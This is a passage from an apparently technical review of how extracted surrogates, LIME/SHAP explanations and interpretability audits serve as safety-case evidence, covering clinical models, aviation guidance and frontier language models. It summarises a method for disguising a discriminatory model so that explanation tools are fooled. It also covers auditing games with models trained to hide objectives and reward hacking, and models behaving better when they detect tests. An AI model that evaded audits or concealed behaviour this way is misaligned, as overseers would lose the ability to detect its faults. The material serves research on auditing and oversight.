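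A more useful figure for a team with one surrogate is the largest share of people on whom any single variant disagrees with the copy. When few units were off, this share was 8% to 10% for income and 4% to 5% for employment. For chest X-rays, where the copies agreed with the original network on about 96% of images, the share stayed below 4.4%. These figures matter little for a claim about overall rates but more for a claim about one patient, because the answer may depend on which of several equally good surrogates the team built. The gap between racial groups also varied among the variants, especially for income and employment.

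These copies were networks of the same design as the originals and weren't human-readable. Baltz and colleagues expect copies of a different design to vary more but didn't test this, so the size of the effect for decision trees or rule lists is unknown.

In their 2021 fairwashing study, Aïvodji and colleagues fixed a level of fidelity and searched for the least and most unfair surrogates that reach it. The range between the two measures how much the choice of surrogate matters. For logistic regression, the range was wider on the income data than on the reoffending data. If surrogates that agree equally well with the model range from fair to very unfair, the fairness of any one of them is weak evidence about the model. The same search would work for other properties, such as whether a surrogate ever discharges patients over 90.

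### Explanations built from artificial inputs

Interventions can separate correlated inputs, but they create unusual ones, such as a patient with very low blood oxygen and a normal pulse. LIME and SHAP both depend on such inputs, and a model may behave differently on them than on real patients.

To explain the decision about one person, LIME makes many altered copies of that person's record by adding random noise to the features. It runs the model on the copies and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. In symbols, it looks for the linear model *g* that minimises

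Σ (*f(x′)* − *g(x′)*)² × closeness(*x′*) + complexity(*g*)

where the sum runs over the altered copies *x′*. The weights in *g* are the explanation. The common version of SHAP also fits a linear model, but it uses different closeness weights and alters the record by replacing some features with typical values from the data.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues observed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that the altered records these methods generate look quite different from real ones, and that an ordinary classifier can learn to tell them apart. A dishonest developer could therefore deploy a model that discriminates against real people but switches to a harmless rule whenever an input looks artificial. LIME and SHAP would then mostly describe the harmless rule.

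"Fooling LIME and SHAP" tested this on data about reoffending, violent crime and credit. Its models decided purely by race or gender on real data, but switched to a harmless rule, based on unrelated features, on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. When the harmless rule used one feature, LIME ranked that feature as most important for every person or community in the reoffending and crime test sets, and for 91% of people in the credit data. SHAP was harder to fool. It failed to rank race or gender first in 84% to 100% of cases when the harmless rule used one feature, and in 67% to 71% when it used two.

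The disguise against SHAP also changed some real decisions that the developer wanted to keep, because the switch sometimes mistook real inputs for artificial ones. The disguised models made the same decision as the original discriminatory ones in only 75% to 91% of real cases. A model disguised against LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor who uses both is harder to deceive. An auditor could have exposed these models without any explanation method by comparing real decisions by race, since the models decided by race alone.

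Slack and colleagues showed that such a disguise is possible but did not show that anyone has deployed one. The weakness extends to other methods that query a model on invented inputs, including TREPAN, which queries the network on invented patients. A fidelity score computed on those patients would be high even if the tree described only the harmless rule.

Explanations can conflict without any manipulation. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applied four methods to one network's prediction of diabetes for a single patient. LIME's explanation treated the patient's body mass index as evidence for diabetes, while SHAP's treated it as evidence against. A third method ranked a family history score first.

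Rawal and colleagues propose judging explanations on real data only. Their test, AXE, takes the features ranked most important in an explanation and finds the real records most similar on those features alone. It then checks whether the model's outputs for those records predict its output for the person in question. If the explanation gives high importance to a feature the model doesn't use on real people, the prediction usually fails. They report that AXE detected the Slack team's manipulation 100% of the time. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the same attack.

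Rawal and colleagues add that AXE can determine when a model uses a protected attribute such as race. That claim is too strong if other features are closely correlated with the attribute. In the two-variable example, *x*₁ and *x*₂ predict the model's output equally well on real data, so AXE would give both explanations the same score. Tests on invented data can separate inputs that always move together in real data, but they can be fooled by the disguise that AXE avoids by using only real data.

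Some patients take medicine that slows the heart, so their pulse may stay low even when their oxygen falls. If the hospital has enough of these patients' records, it can use them to check whether the network's advice follows oxygen or pulse, without inventing patients.

### Agreement that fails on new inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a simplified copy of a network still matches it on inputs unlike those used to make the copy. Small two-layer transformers were trained on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested at most ten deep. The transformers had to predict the right closing bracket at least ten positions after its opening one. They were right every time on familiar patterns of opening and closing, almost every time on new patterns, and about 75% of the time on strings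 with deeper nesting.

They then simplified one part of the network, the attention in its second layer, in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions.** An attention head compares lists of numbers to decide which earlier positions to use. This version keeps only the few directions in which the lists vary most.
- **Clusters.** This version sorts the lists into groups and replaces each list with its group's average.
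- **One position only.** An attention head normally spreads its attention over several positions. This version gives all of it to the highest-scoring one.

The simplified network with only four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, both it and the version with clusters did considerably worse than the original. A version with eight dimensions also failed on many strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original got right, so someone who studied these simplified versions would have underestimated the original network.

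The third version erred in the other direction. It matched the network on familiar and new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so it hid some of the network's failures. The automata extracted from transformers trained on Parity had the same fault to a far greater degree because, unlike the transformers, they were correct at any length.

A surrogate that underestimates the network's abilities is worse when a team argues that the network lacks some dangerous ability, while one that overestimates them is worse when the team argues that the network will keep working in unfamiliar conditions.

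Friedman and colleagues attributed part of the underestimate to information the simplification discarded. The lower-dimensional copies kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth. This was often enough for familiar strings, but the network used finer distinctions on unfamiliar ones.

They repeated the test with four-layer transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. Simplified copies matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to the right bracket. The largest gaps came when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention head that seems to do this copying cut agreement to 75% on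 Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would produce bigger gaps. A related case is the transcoder that failed on a disguised malware request in a much larger model. Making the simplified copy from a wider range of inputs might help, for instance by including deeply nested strings when forming the clusters. Even then, a method that keeps whatever varies most could drop a feature that varies little overall but determines the output in rare cases.

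## Testing an extraction method where the right answer is known

Nobody has an independent account of what most networks compute, so a team that extracts a surrogate usually can't tell what the method left out or made up. The team can estimate how often the method goes wrong by testing it on models where the right answer is known. One test is to plant a fault in a model and see whether the method reveals it. If the method misses planted faults, its failure to find a fault in another model is poor evidence that none exists. Another test is to apply the method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method still reports learned structure, then finding a mechanism in a trained network is poor evidence that the mechanism is there.

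### Faults planted in image classifiers

Earlier researchers had tested explanations on single faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, made the tests systematic by sorting faults according to whether they arise in the training data, the weights or the test-time inputs.

In one test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs on images that showed every bird against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network learned to rely on the backgrounds. When shown a background with no animal, it gave the label paired with that background 97% of the time. The researchers then used fifteen explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, to produce heat maps meant to show which pixels mattered, and compared these with an ideal map that marks only the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, thirteen methods scored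 between 0.44 and 0.70 and two scored below 0.08, although all fifteen did well on a looser comparison.

Other faults were harder to see. When 10% of the training images had the wrong label, the heat maps for those images looked much the same as with the right label. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's upper layers with random weights, several methods produced almost unchanged maps, so those maps can't be evidence about what the upper layers do.

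Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people whether a company should sell various dog-breed classifiers, showing them each model's predictions and heat maps. People firmly rejected most of the faulty models, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They were less certain about the model that relied on backgrounds. With one of the three heat-map methods, its median rating was 3 out of 5, the same as for a sound model.

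In these tests the researchers knew which fault to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanations often confirm a fault that is already suspected but are poor at revealing an unexpected one. Safety teams most need help finding the unexpected faults.

### An audit of 32 clinical models

In November 2026, Liu and Yang reported a planted-fault test on models trained on real patients. Using records from a trial with 19,435 stroke patients, they trained four kinds of model, including small neural networks, to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. This gave eight clean models. They made three flawed copies of each by adding a function δ to the model's log-odds:

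*f′(x)* = *f(x)* + δ(*x*)

Each copy had one of three flaws:

- **An underestimated subgroup.** The log-odds are 1.0 too low for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half their field of vision. This turns a risk of 50% into 27%.
- **A reversed risk factor.** Drowsiness, for example, lowers the predicted risk by as much as it should raise it.
- **An arbitrary step.** The log-odds jump up or down by 1.0 at some cut-off, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159.

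The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It didn't know which models had a planted flaw, and it could only send inputs to the models and analyse their predictions with a calculation tool. It audited each of the 32 models three times, each time writing a surrogate and a list of problems. Liu and Yang judged the replies with programs whose rules they had fixed before the first run. For comparison, they fitted a standard surrogate of the kind an analyst might use and wrote a script that searches for flaws.

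| | GPT-6 Astra | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mean R² of the surrogates | 0.976 | 0.959 (analyst's surrogate) |
| Mean R² for neural networks only | 0.941 | 0.925 (analyst's surrogate) |
| Terms in a surrogate | 128 (median) | 42 (analyst's surrogate) |
| Planted flaws found | 69 of 72 runs | 24 of 24 models (script) |

Both kinds of surrogate were least faithful to the neural networks. Giving Astra the weights of the two clean networks raised R² only from 0.947 to 0.951. The surrogates were also long, and Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician can't take in 128 terms at a glance.

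The three runs on each flawed model always agreed, so the 69 successful runs amount to 23 successes in 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%. Astra missed the reversal of the weakest risk factor in all three runs. The script's perfect record is less impressive because Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra's prompt also defined a "problem" as one of the same three kinds. The study therefore doesn't show what either would find if the kinds of flaw weren't known in advance.

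All but one of the flaws were also common, affecting at least 6% of patients. The exception, a reversal of the effect of unconsciousness, affected only 1% of patients but changed their log-odds by 3.85 on average. The study doesn't show whether Astra would detect a shift of 1.0 in a group as small as the hospital's patients with low oxygen (0.8%).

### Why a high fidelity score would not reveal the flaw

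Suppose a surrogate copies a flawed model perfectly, except that it leaves out a shift of −1.0 on 10% of patients. It is then wrong by 1.0 for those patients and exactly right for the rest, so its average squared error is 0.1. Lowering the surrogate's constant term by 0.1 makes the errors 0.9 and 0.1, and the average falls to

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09

Other terms in the surrogate might absorb more of the shift, so leaving it out adds at most 0.09 to the unexplained variance. Assuming the model's log-odds have a variance of 2.25, R² falls by at most 0.09 / 2.25 = 0.04. A surrogate that misses the flaw completely can still have an R² of 0.96, about the average for the analyst's surrogates. For a subgroup of 6%, the smallest that Liu and Yang planted, the same calculation gives 0.975, almost exactly Astra's average.

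One of the flawed models confirms this without any assumption about variance. It underestimates the risk for patients who had taken aspirin before the trial and had visible stroke damage on their brain scan. The analyst's surrogate has no term for that combination, so it can't represent the flaw, yet its R² for this model was at least 0.950. Astra's success at finding flaws comes from its lists of problems, which Liu and Yang judged separately from the surrogates.

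### Problems reported in clean models

Those lists contained much more than the planted flaws. Astra reported 1,132 problems, and programs could check 1,089 of them against the models. A reported subgroup or step usually had to have an effect of at least 0.25 log-odds to pass. Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% of reports to fail, but 60% did. They then sorted the failures, using categories they chose after seeing the results:

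| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| In the model, but with an effect below 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all the reports in the second row were small steps in tree-based models, whose predictions change in steps anyway. The median size was 0.15 and some were below 0.05, so most failures were real but small.

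In 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, Astra still listed at least one problem. Its lists averaged 17.3 problems for clean models and 10.0 for flawed ones. When it found a planted flaw, it nearly always listed that flaw first. On clean models, the first problem listed passed the check in only 6 runs and was absent from the model in 11. "Clean" means only that nobody planted a flaw, so some of the reports may describe faults that the model learned from the data. Even so, a team couldn't tell from a list alone whether the model had a serious flaw. It would have to check each item by querying the model, which takes little effort.

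An earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), used simulated patients to train two groups of networks. One group learned a planted relationship between the risk of death and made-up laboratory values, which medical knowledge could not help identify. The other learned from data with no such relationship. With a calculation tool, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs on the first group and raised no false alarm in 21 runs on the second, though with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%.

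In that study, a false alarm was a sizeable effect in the surrogate at one of the places where other networks had a planted relationship. Astra also listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run on the networks without a planted relationship. These were small irregularities that existed in the networks but not in the simulated patients. They are correct as findings about the network but would be false as findings about patients, so anyone who reports a false-alarm rate has to say which kind of claim it covers.

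### Rare triggers

Faults that affect only a small set of inputs are harder to find. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks to decide whether a request for radiotherapy planning could go to automated planning or needed a physicist. Four written rules determined the right answer. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, received the rules and the weights but couldn't run any code.

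Opus named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, including all 15 in which training had hidden one of the rules or moved a threshold. The other three had a hidden trigger that made them wrongly approve requests naming a missing body structure, but only if the volume to be irradiated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Opus found one of these three. When it was not forced to give a verdict, it cleared only two of five healthy networks. Running the networks and comparing their decisions with the written rules detected every flaw.

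Researchers also have to check that their controls work as intended. Nusrat and Nusrat trained three networks as healthy controls and had to discard them, because each made thousands of errors on the test requests.

### Auditing games for language models

An auditing game applies the same idea to language models. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

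Human teams can't repeat an auditing game, because they know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to them. After investigating a model, the agent submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

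The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which wrote varied passages of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internals helped less. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features, gave little benefit overall. In one case they raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but other tools reached 14 or 15.

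Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the models to conceal it. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker concealment training, but 22.2% for models that learned it from example conversations and had stronger concealment training. A success rate measured on one group would be misleading for the other. These figures also don't measure false alarms, because wrong guesses carried no penalty.

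*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the AuditBench models before using them. A model passed if it showed its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. Failing to find a behaviour that a model hardly shows is weak evidence against an auditor.

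Even a well-planted behaviour may be unlike one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training leaves traces that could make their models easier to audit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

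*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations of random networks from all of these methods:

- feature attribution, which includes the heat maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested
- probing, which trains a small model to read some property, such as whether a review is positive, from a network's activations
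- sparse autoencoders
- circuit discovery, which looks for a small part of the network that is enough to produce a behaviour
- causal abstraction, which matches parts of the network to the steps of a simple algorithm and tests the match with interventions

The last two methods intervene on the network, so using interventions doesn't by itself prevent the problem.

A random network can yield such results because much of the information in its input survives the random calculations. The paper demonstrates this with probes on BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do reliably better than the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. In another model, probes for the map locations of places clearly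 beat the random versions by the final layers, so training had added something there.

The comparison gives a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if training had made no difference. With *B* random networks, the estimate is

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 19 random networks matches the trained one, *p* is 1/20, or 0.05.

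The paper calls this test a low bar and proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which forms it may take and how they will measure its errors. They would then report the remaining error and uncertainty and test the explanation against specific alternatives. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses.

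Using a random network doesn't resolve every ambiguity. Suppose two internal units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. With the input on, switching off either unit alone leaves the output on, which refutes the explanation that mentions only that unit.

A random network still computes something, so an explanation of it may be correct, which limits what the control can test. If a decision tree imitates a random network well, its rules accurately describe that network's outputs. The control is useful for testing claims about what a network learned in training or which mechanism it uses. It has little bearing on the hospital's claim that the network never discharges a patient with low oxygen.

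### Choosing a control that is hard to beat

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to randomised versions of them. They had another language model describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, trained and random models got similar scores, especially at the largest size. The scores did not reflect how the features differed. Features in random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

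Other measures do better. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that probes reached 94% accuracy on a trained model and 84% on a random one. Most of its supervised measures favoured the trained model, but one measure gave the random model a higher score. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) left the network unchanged and froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. Fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more of the variance in all 30 comparisons, but were significantly better at editing the model's behaviour in only 20. With three runs per version, the tests could easily have missed smaller differences.

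An explanation that depends on what the network learned should change when the weights do. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), replacing the final part of an image classifier with random values reduced its accuracy at identifying bird species from 92.0% to 1.5%. The new explanations had a rank correlation of 0 with the old ones.

Some controls are too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations, whose solutions vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a physical quantity's values destroys this smoothness, so every smooth quantity beats its shuffled version. *PhysSAE* instead compares each network with untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, and counts a result only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of their scores.

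Beating a good control doesn't prove that an explanation is right. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labelled features by the word they were most associated with, using a test that rejected all 16 fake features. The researchers then switched off 405 real features that had passed. For 45% of them, this impaired prediction of the associated word significantly more than prediction of other words, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about equally active. The labels were therefore informative, but the intervention didn't support more than half of them. Some of those may still be right, because an intervention can miss an effect that is weak or that another part of the network compensates for.

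## How safety cases and standards treat explanations today

To put its decision tree into a safety case, the hospital could start from a published template. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) sets out a reusable argument that people can understand a system well enough for its intended use.

### A template with fidelity as one of its claims

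Ward and Habli draw the argument as a tree of claims. The top claim has blanks for a team to fill in: this model is sufficiently interpretable, in this sense, in this context. Three claims support it:

- **Right method.** The method explains the right thing, and the explanation is faithful enough to the model.
- **Right context.** Explanations reach the right people, in the right place and at the right time. A doctor may need one alongside every diagnosis, whereas an autonomous vehicle may need to provide one only after an incident.
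- **Right format.** The people who receive the explanation can understand it.

Fidelity is half of one of the three claims. Ward and Habli ask for "some desired level of fidelity in the given context" and let the team choose the level and the measure. They also warn that explanations with high fidelity can mislead, but the template has no test for this. The hospital could fill in "99%" and have an argument that looks complete, although that score provides no information about patients with low oxygen.

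The top claim is also only that doctors understand the network well enough, so even a perfect argument of this form would not show that the network is safe. Ward and Habli intend the argument as one part of a larger safety case, and they expect its role to change. Explanations help engineers find weaknesses in the data and the model during development, then help users understand individual decisions after deployment.

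Ward and Habli's worked example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease using two neural networks. The first turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and the second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral recommendation. Nobody can interpret either network, but doctors can follow the system's overall logic because they also identify the tissues before they make a diagnosis. Ward and Habli argue that this explanation is faithful by definition, because the explanation is the system's structure itself.

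That is correct, and because the second network receives only the map, nothing in the scan can affect the diagnosis unless it affects the map. This is a useful claim about the system, and it needs no fidelity score because no surrogate is involved. However, a doctor who looks at the map may not notice everything in it that the second network uses, such as a boundary that has moved by a few pixels. The structure also doesn't limit what either network may output. If the second network failed to refer a patient whose map showed obvious damage, a doctor could catch the mistake, but only by checking the map.

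### Evidence for a network that advises on ventilators

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) presents part of a safety case for a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient on a ventilator will be ready to have the breathing tube removed within the next hour. If doctors remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long exposes the patient to complications such as pneumonia.

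They first had to justify using a network. It scored 0.923 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. They therefore chose the network and explained it afterwards with three methods, none of which was a surrogate or a rule set.

| Claim in the safety case | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of trained model respects the safety requirement | Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a prediction | The most influential training examples for one test patient |
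| The model relies on clinically valid factors | DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input and divides the difference among the input features | A ranking of the features, averaged over the dataset |
| The model is robust | Counterfactual examples, which are altered records that receive the opposite prediction | Three altered versions of one patient's record |

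Jia and colleagues used influence functions to decide whether to train the network on patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours. Doctors might have removed the tube too early in these cases, so the network could learn to repeat the mistake. The team trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained without them was right. Three of the 15 training examples that most harmed the prediction came from these patients, and the team decided to leave out the whole group.

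This is weak evidence for the decision. Three out of 15 means little unless we know what share of all the training examples came from such patients. One test patient also can't show which network is better overall. Comparing the two networks on every test patient where they disagree would address that question without an explanation method.

The DeepLIFT ranking put the patient's level of sedation first, followed by the oxygen concentration the ventilator supplied, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Clinicians and the medical literature supported this order, which makes it plausible, but it may still be unfaithful to the network. An average close to zero also doesn't rule out a large effect of ethnicity on a small number of patients.

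For DeepLIFT and the counterfactual examples, the safety case includes a claim that the choice of method was reasonable, which is the closest it comes to a linking premise. The evidence is a set of written reasons about the method in general, such as DeepLIFT's ability to handle sudden changes in the network's gradient. Jia and colleagues report no test of whether the ranking was right for this network, such as changing the highly ranked inputs and measuring the effect on its predictions.

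The counterfactual examples have a different weakness. The network gave the patient a score of 0.93, where a score above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. The search found three altered records that scored below 0.5, each with at least five features changed. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness for that patient. But the search shows only that changing five features can reverse the prediction, not that changing fewer can't. A claim of robustness needs proof from a verifier that no smaller change would reverse it.

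Jia and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say one patient can't establish robustness, researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanation methods, and their evidence would not justify using the network on patients. They conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient. They also recommend generating new explanations whenever the model changes, so an old surrogate shouldn't remain in a safety case after the network is retrained.

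Jia and colleagues considered using extracted rules to show that the network relies on valid factors, but preferred feature rankings for three reasons. Clinicians say they want to know which factors drive a prediction. Experts can agree on important factors more easily than on rules, especially for the complex tasks where machine learning is most useful. Waiting for experts to agree on rules could also delay regulatory approval. Jia and colleagues cite evidence that a clinician may distrust an extracted rule even if it is 100% accurate on test data.

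These are good reasons to show doctors a ranking, but they concern what people will accept, not what the evidence proves. Unlike a ranking with blood oxygen at the top, a rule can express the claim that the network never advises discharge when oxygen is below 88%, and a verifier may be able to check that claim.

### Neural networks in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working out what evidence to require for neural networks in aircraft. In 2020 and 2021, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, studied a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) present the results in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a non-binding report that updates the 2021 version.

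Cima and colleagues doubt that a simple model of a whole complex network can be both faithful and easy to understand. A local surrogate has a better chance, but its designer has to trade off how closely it matches the network, how large a region it covers and how simple it is. The report sets no minimum for fidelity. It also doesn't pursue deploying a readable model instead, because Cima and colleagues assume that one couldn't perform well enough for these applications.

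Their main argument for safety therefore relies on data quality, a controlled training process, and statistical guarantees that performance on test data will carry over to real flights, rather than on a readable copy. These guarantees hold only if the test images represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. Cima and colleagues see explanation methods as a way to look for violations of that assumption.

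One aircraft detector labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. The training images included a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part, which was suggested as the cause. Running the network on the image confirms the error, whether or not that explanation is right.

Explanations are much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong with a network than that something is. Cima and colleagues note that noisy patterns in a network's first layer may mean it needs more training, but clean patterns don't show that it has had enough. They call such methods "sanity checks" and warn that using them blindly can create false confidence. They want developers to set precise requirements in advance, partly because people tend to see what they expect in an explanation.

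They also suggest treating these checks as a statistical test, in which developers would collect enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that the network uses its data in a way that doesn't match the operating conditions. But a search that finds no fault is weak evidence against that hypothesis unless the method has also done well at detecting planted faults.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

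In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA separates explanations for engineers, regulators and accident investigators from explanations for users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

A developer should list which engineers, regulators and investigators need explanations and what they need them for. The explanations should at least help to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias and support the "absence of unintended behaviours". The developer should then identify and document methods that meet these needs. EASA mentions local surrogates among its examples of such methods.

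The objectives in this part of the guidance specify no fidelity measure or minimum score. This leaves a large gap between the goal and the evidence, because naming a method does not establish that unintended behaviour is absent in every case. EASA describes explainability as a key area of current research and expects to add objectives as better techniques emerge. Other objectives in the same part may do more for safety. Under these, systems should indicate their confidence, monitor whether inputs stay within the operating domain, and record enough data for investigators to reconstruct an accident.

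Users' need for explanations depends on the AI's role. A system that highlights nearby aircraft needs no explanations beyond existing design rules, while one that recommends a diversion route does. EASA lists five attributes for these explanations: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. An explanation is relevant if it lets the user judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. The attributes cover more than faithfulness, because a pilot under time pressure could use even an accurate explanation badly. However, they serve a different purpose from proving a property of the network before deployment.

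EASA discusses the accuracy of surrogates in the same document, but in this case the network is the surrogate. Engineers sometimes train a machine learning model to imitate a slow physics simulation, for example to calculate loads on a structure. EASA says the developer should record how accurate the simulation is, and should identify, document and reduce the extra uncertainty that the surrogate adds. It describes such a model as "another step away from reality". If the surrogate replaces the simulation entirely, it should be as credible as the simulation, or the developer should compensate for the difference.

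The same reasoning applies to a decision tree extracted from a network. The tree can misrepresent the network, which adds to any errors the network itself makes, and a safety case has to cover both. But EASA wrote these two objectives for models that imitate simulations, so the objectives as written don't apply to extracted trees.

Issue 02 is guidance, and EASA is now developing rules based on it, according to the terms of reference for that work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. On November 10, 2025, the agency published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07. EASA wrote its detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) didn't include the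 second proposal in a list of its recent work prepared for a September conference.

The list did include a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on June 3, 2026. The draft adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI and more autonomous systems. EASA accepted comments on it until August 12. A developer who cites NPA 2025-07 or the draft of Issue 03 in a safety case should therefore state that the document is a proposal.

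In its conference paper, EASA says that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. It also proposes that an AI-based tool that aviation organisations use in their work may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Under the same proposal, the tool should need approval to a standard that matches the risk if people rely on its output without such a check.

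This principle would suit rule extraction well. The extraction method might not need its own approval if a verifier proved every rule in the safety case. A team that relied on unverified rules would need evidence that the method was reliable.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, covers AI in functions that keep machinery and other equipment safe. It is a technical report, which provides information and contains no requirements, so it can't oblige anyone to demonstrate fidelity. It sorts AI technologies into those to which engineers can apply existing safety standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which nobody yet knows which methods would be enough. ISO/IEC TS 6254, from 2025, deals with explainability more directly and describes methods that can serve different groups of people.

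### Evidence from inside frontier models

Developers of large language models can't point to a readable structure like that of the eye-disease system. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) surveys the arguments they could make instead. It rates arguments from interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, as strong in principle but weak to moderate in practice. They could be strong because someone who could fully read a model's reasoning might learn whether it would behave differently when it detected that it wasn't being tested, which is hard to establish with behavioural tests alone.

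Anthropic addressed a narrower version of this question in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The model's outputs often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, so it might have behaved well because it was being tested. Researchers suppressed internal representations linked to recognising artificial scenarios and ran tests again. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases. Anthropic concluded that the representations probably caused some of the good behaviour, but that even without them the model would probably misbehave no more often than other recent Claude models.

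The internal evidence here supported a safety claim that still rested on observed behaviour. The intervention addressed a defeater, the possibility that the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. This was a sensible use of imperfect tools because it didn't require a complete account of the model. But the researchers could suppress only the representations they had found, so the model may have had other ways to recognise a test.

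Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability tools are unlikely to provide highly reliable evidence that a model is safe. They can reveal signs of misalignment, but it is much harder to show that a model has none, because current methods leave errors and may miss important parts of the computation. He doesn't think behavioural tests can provide such evidence either, and he recommends combining several imperfect methods.

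Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been more hopeful, writing in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a tool could detect most problems and still be unable to rule out a particular one.

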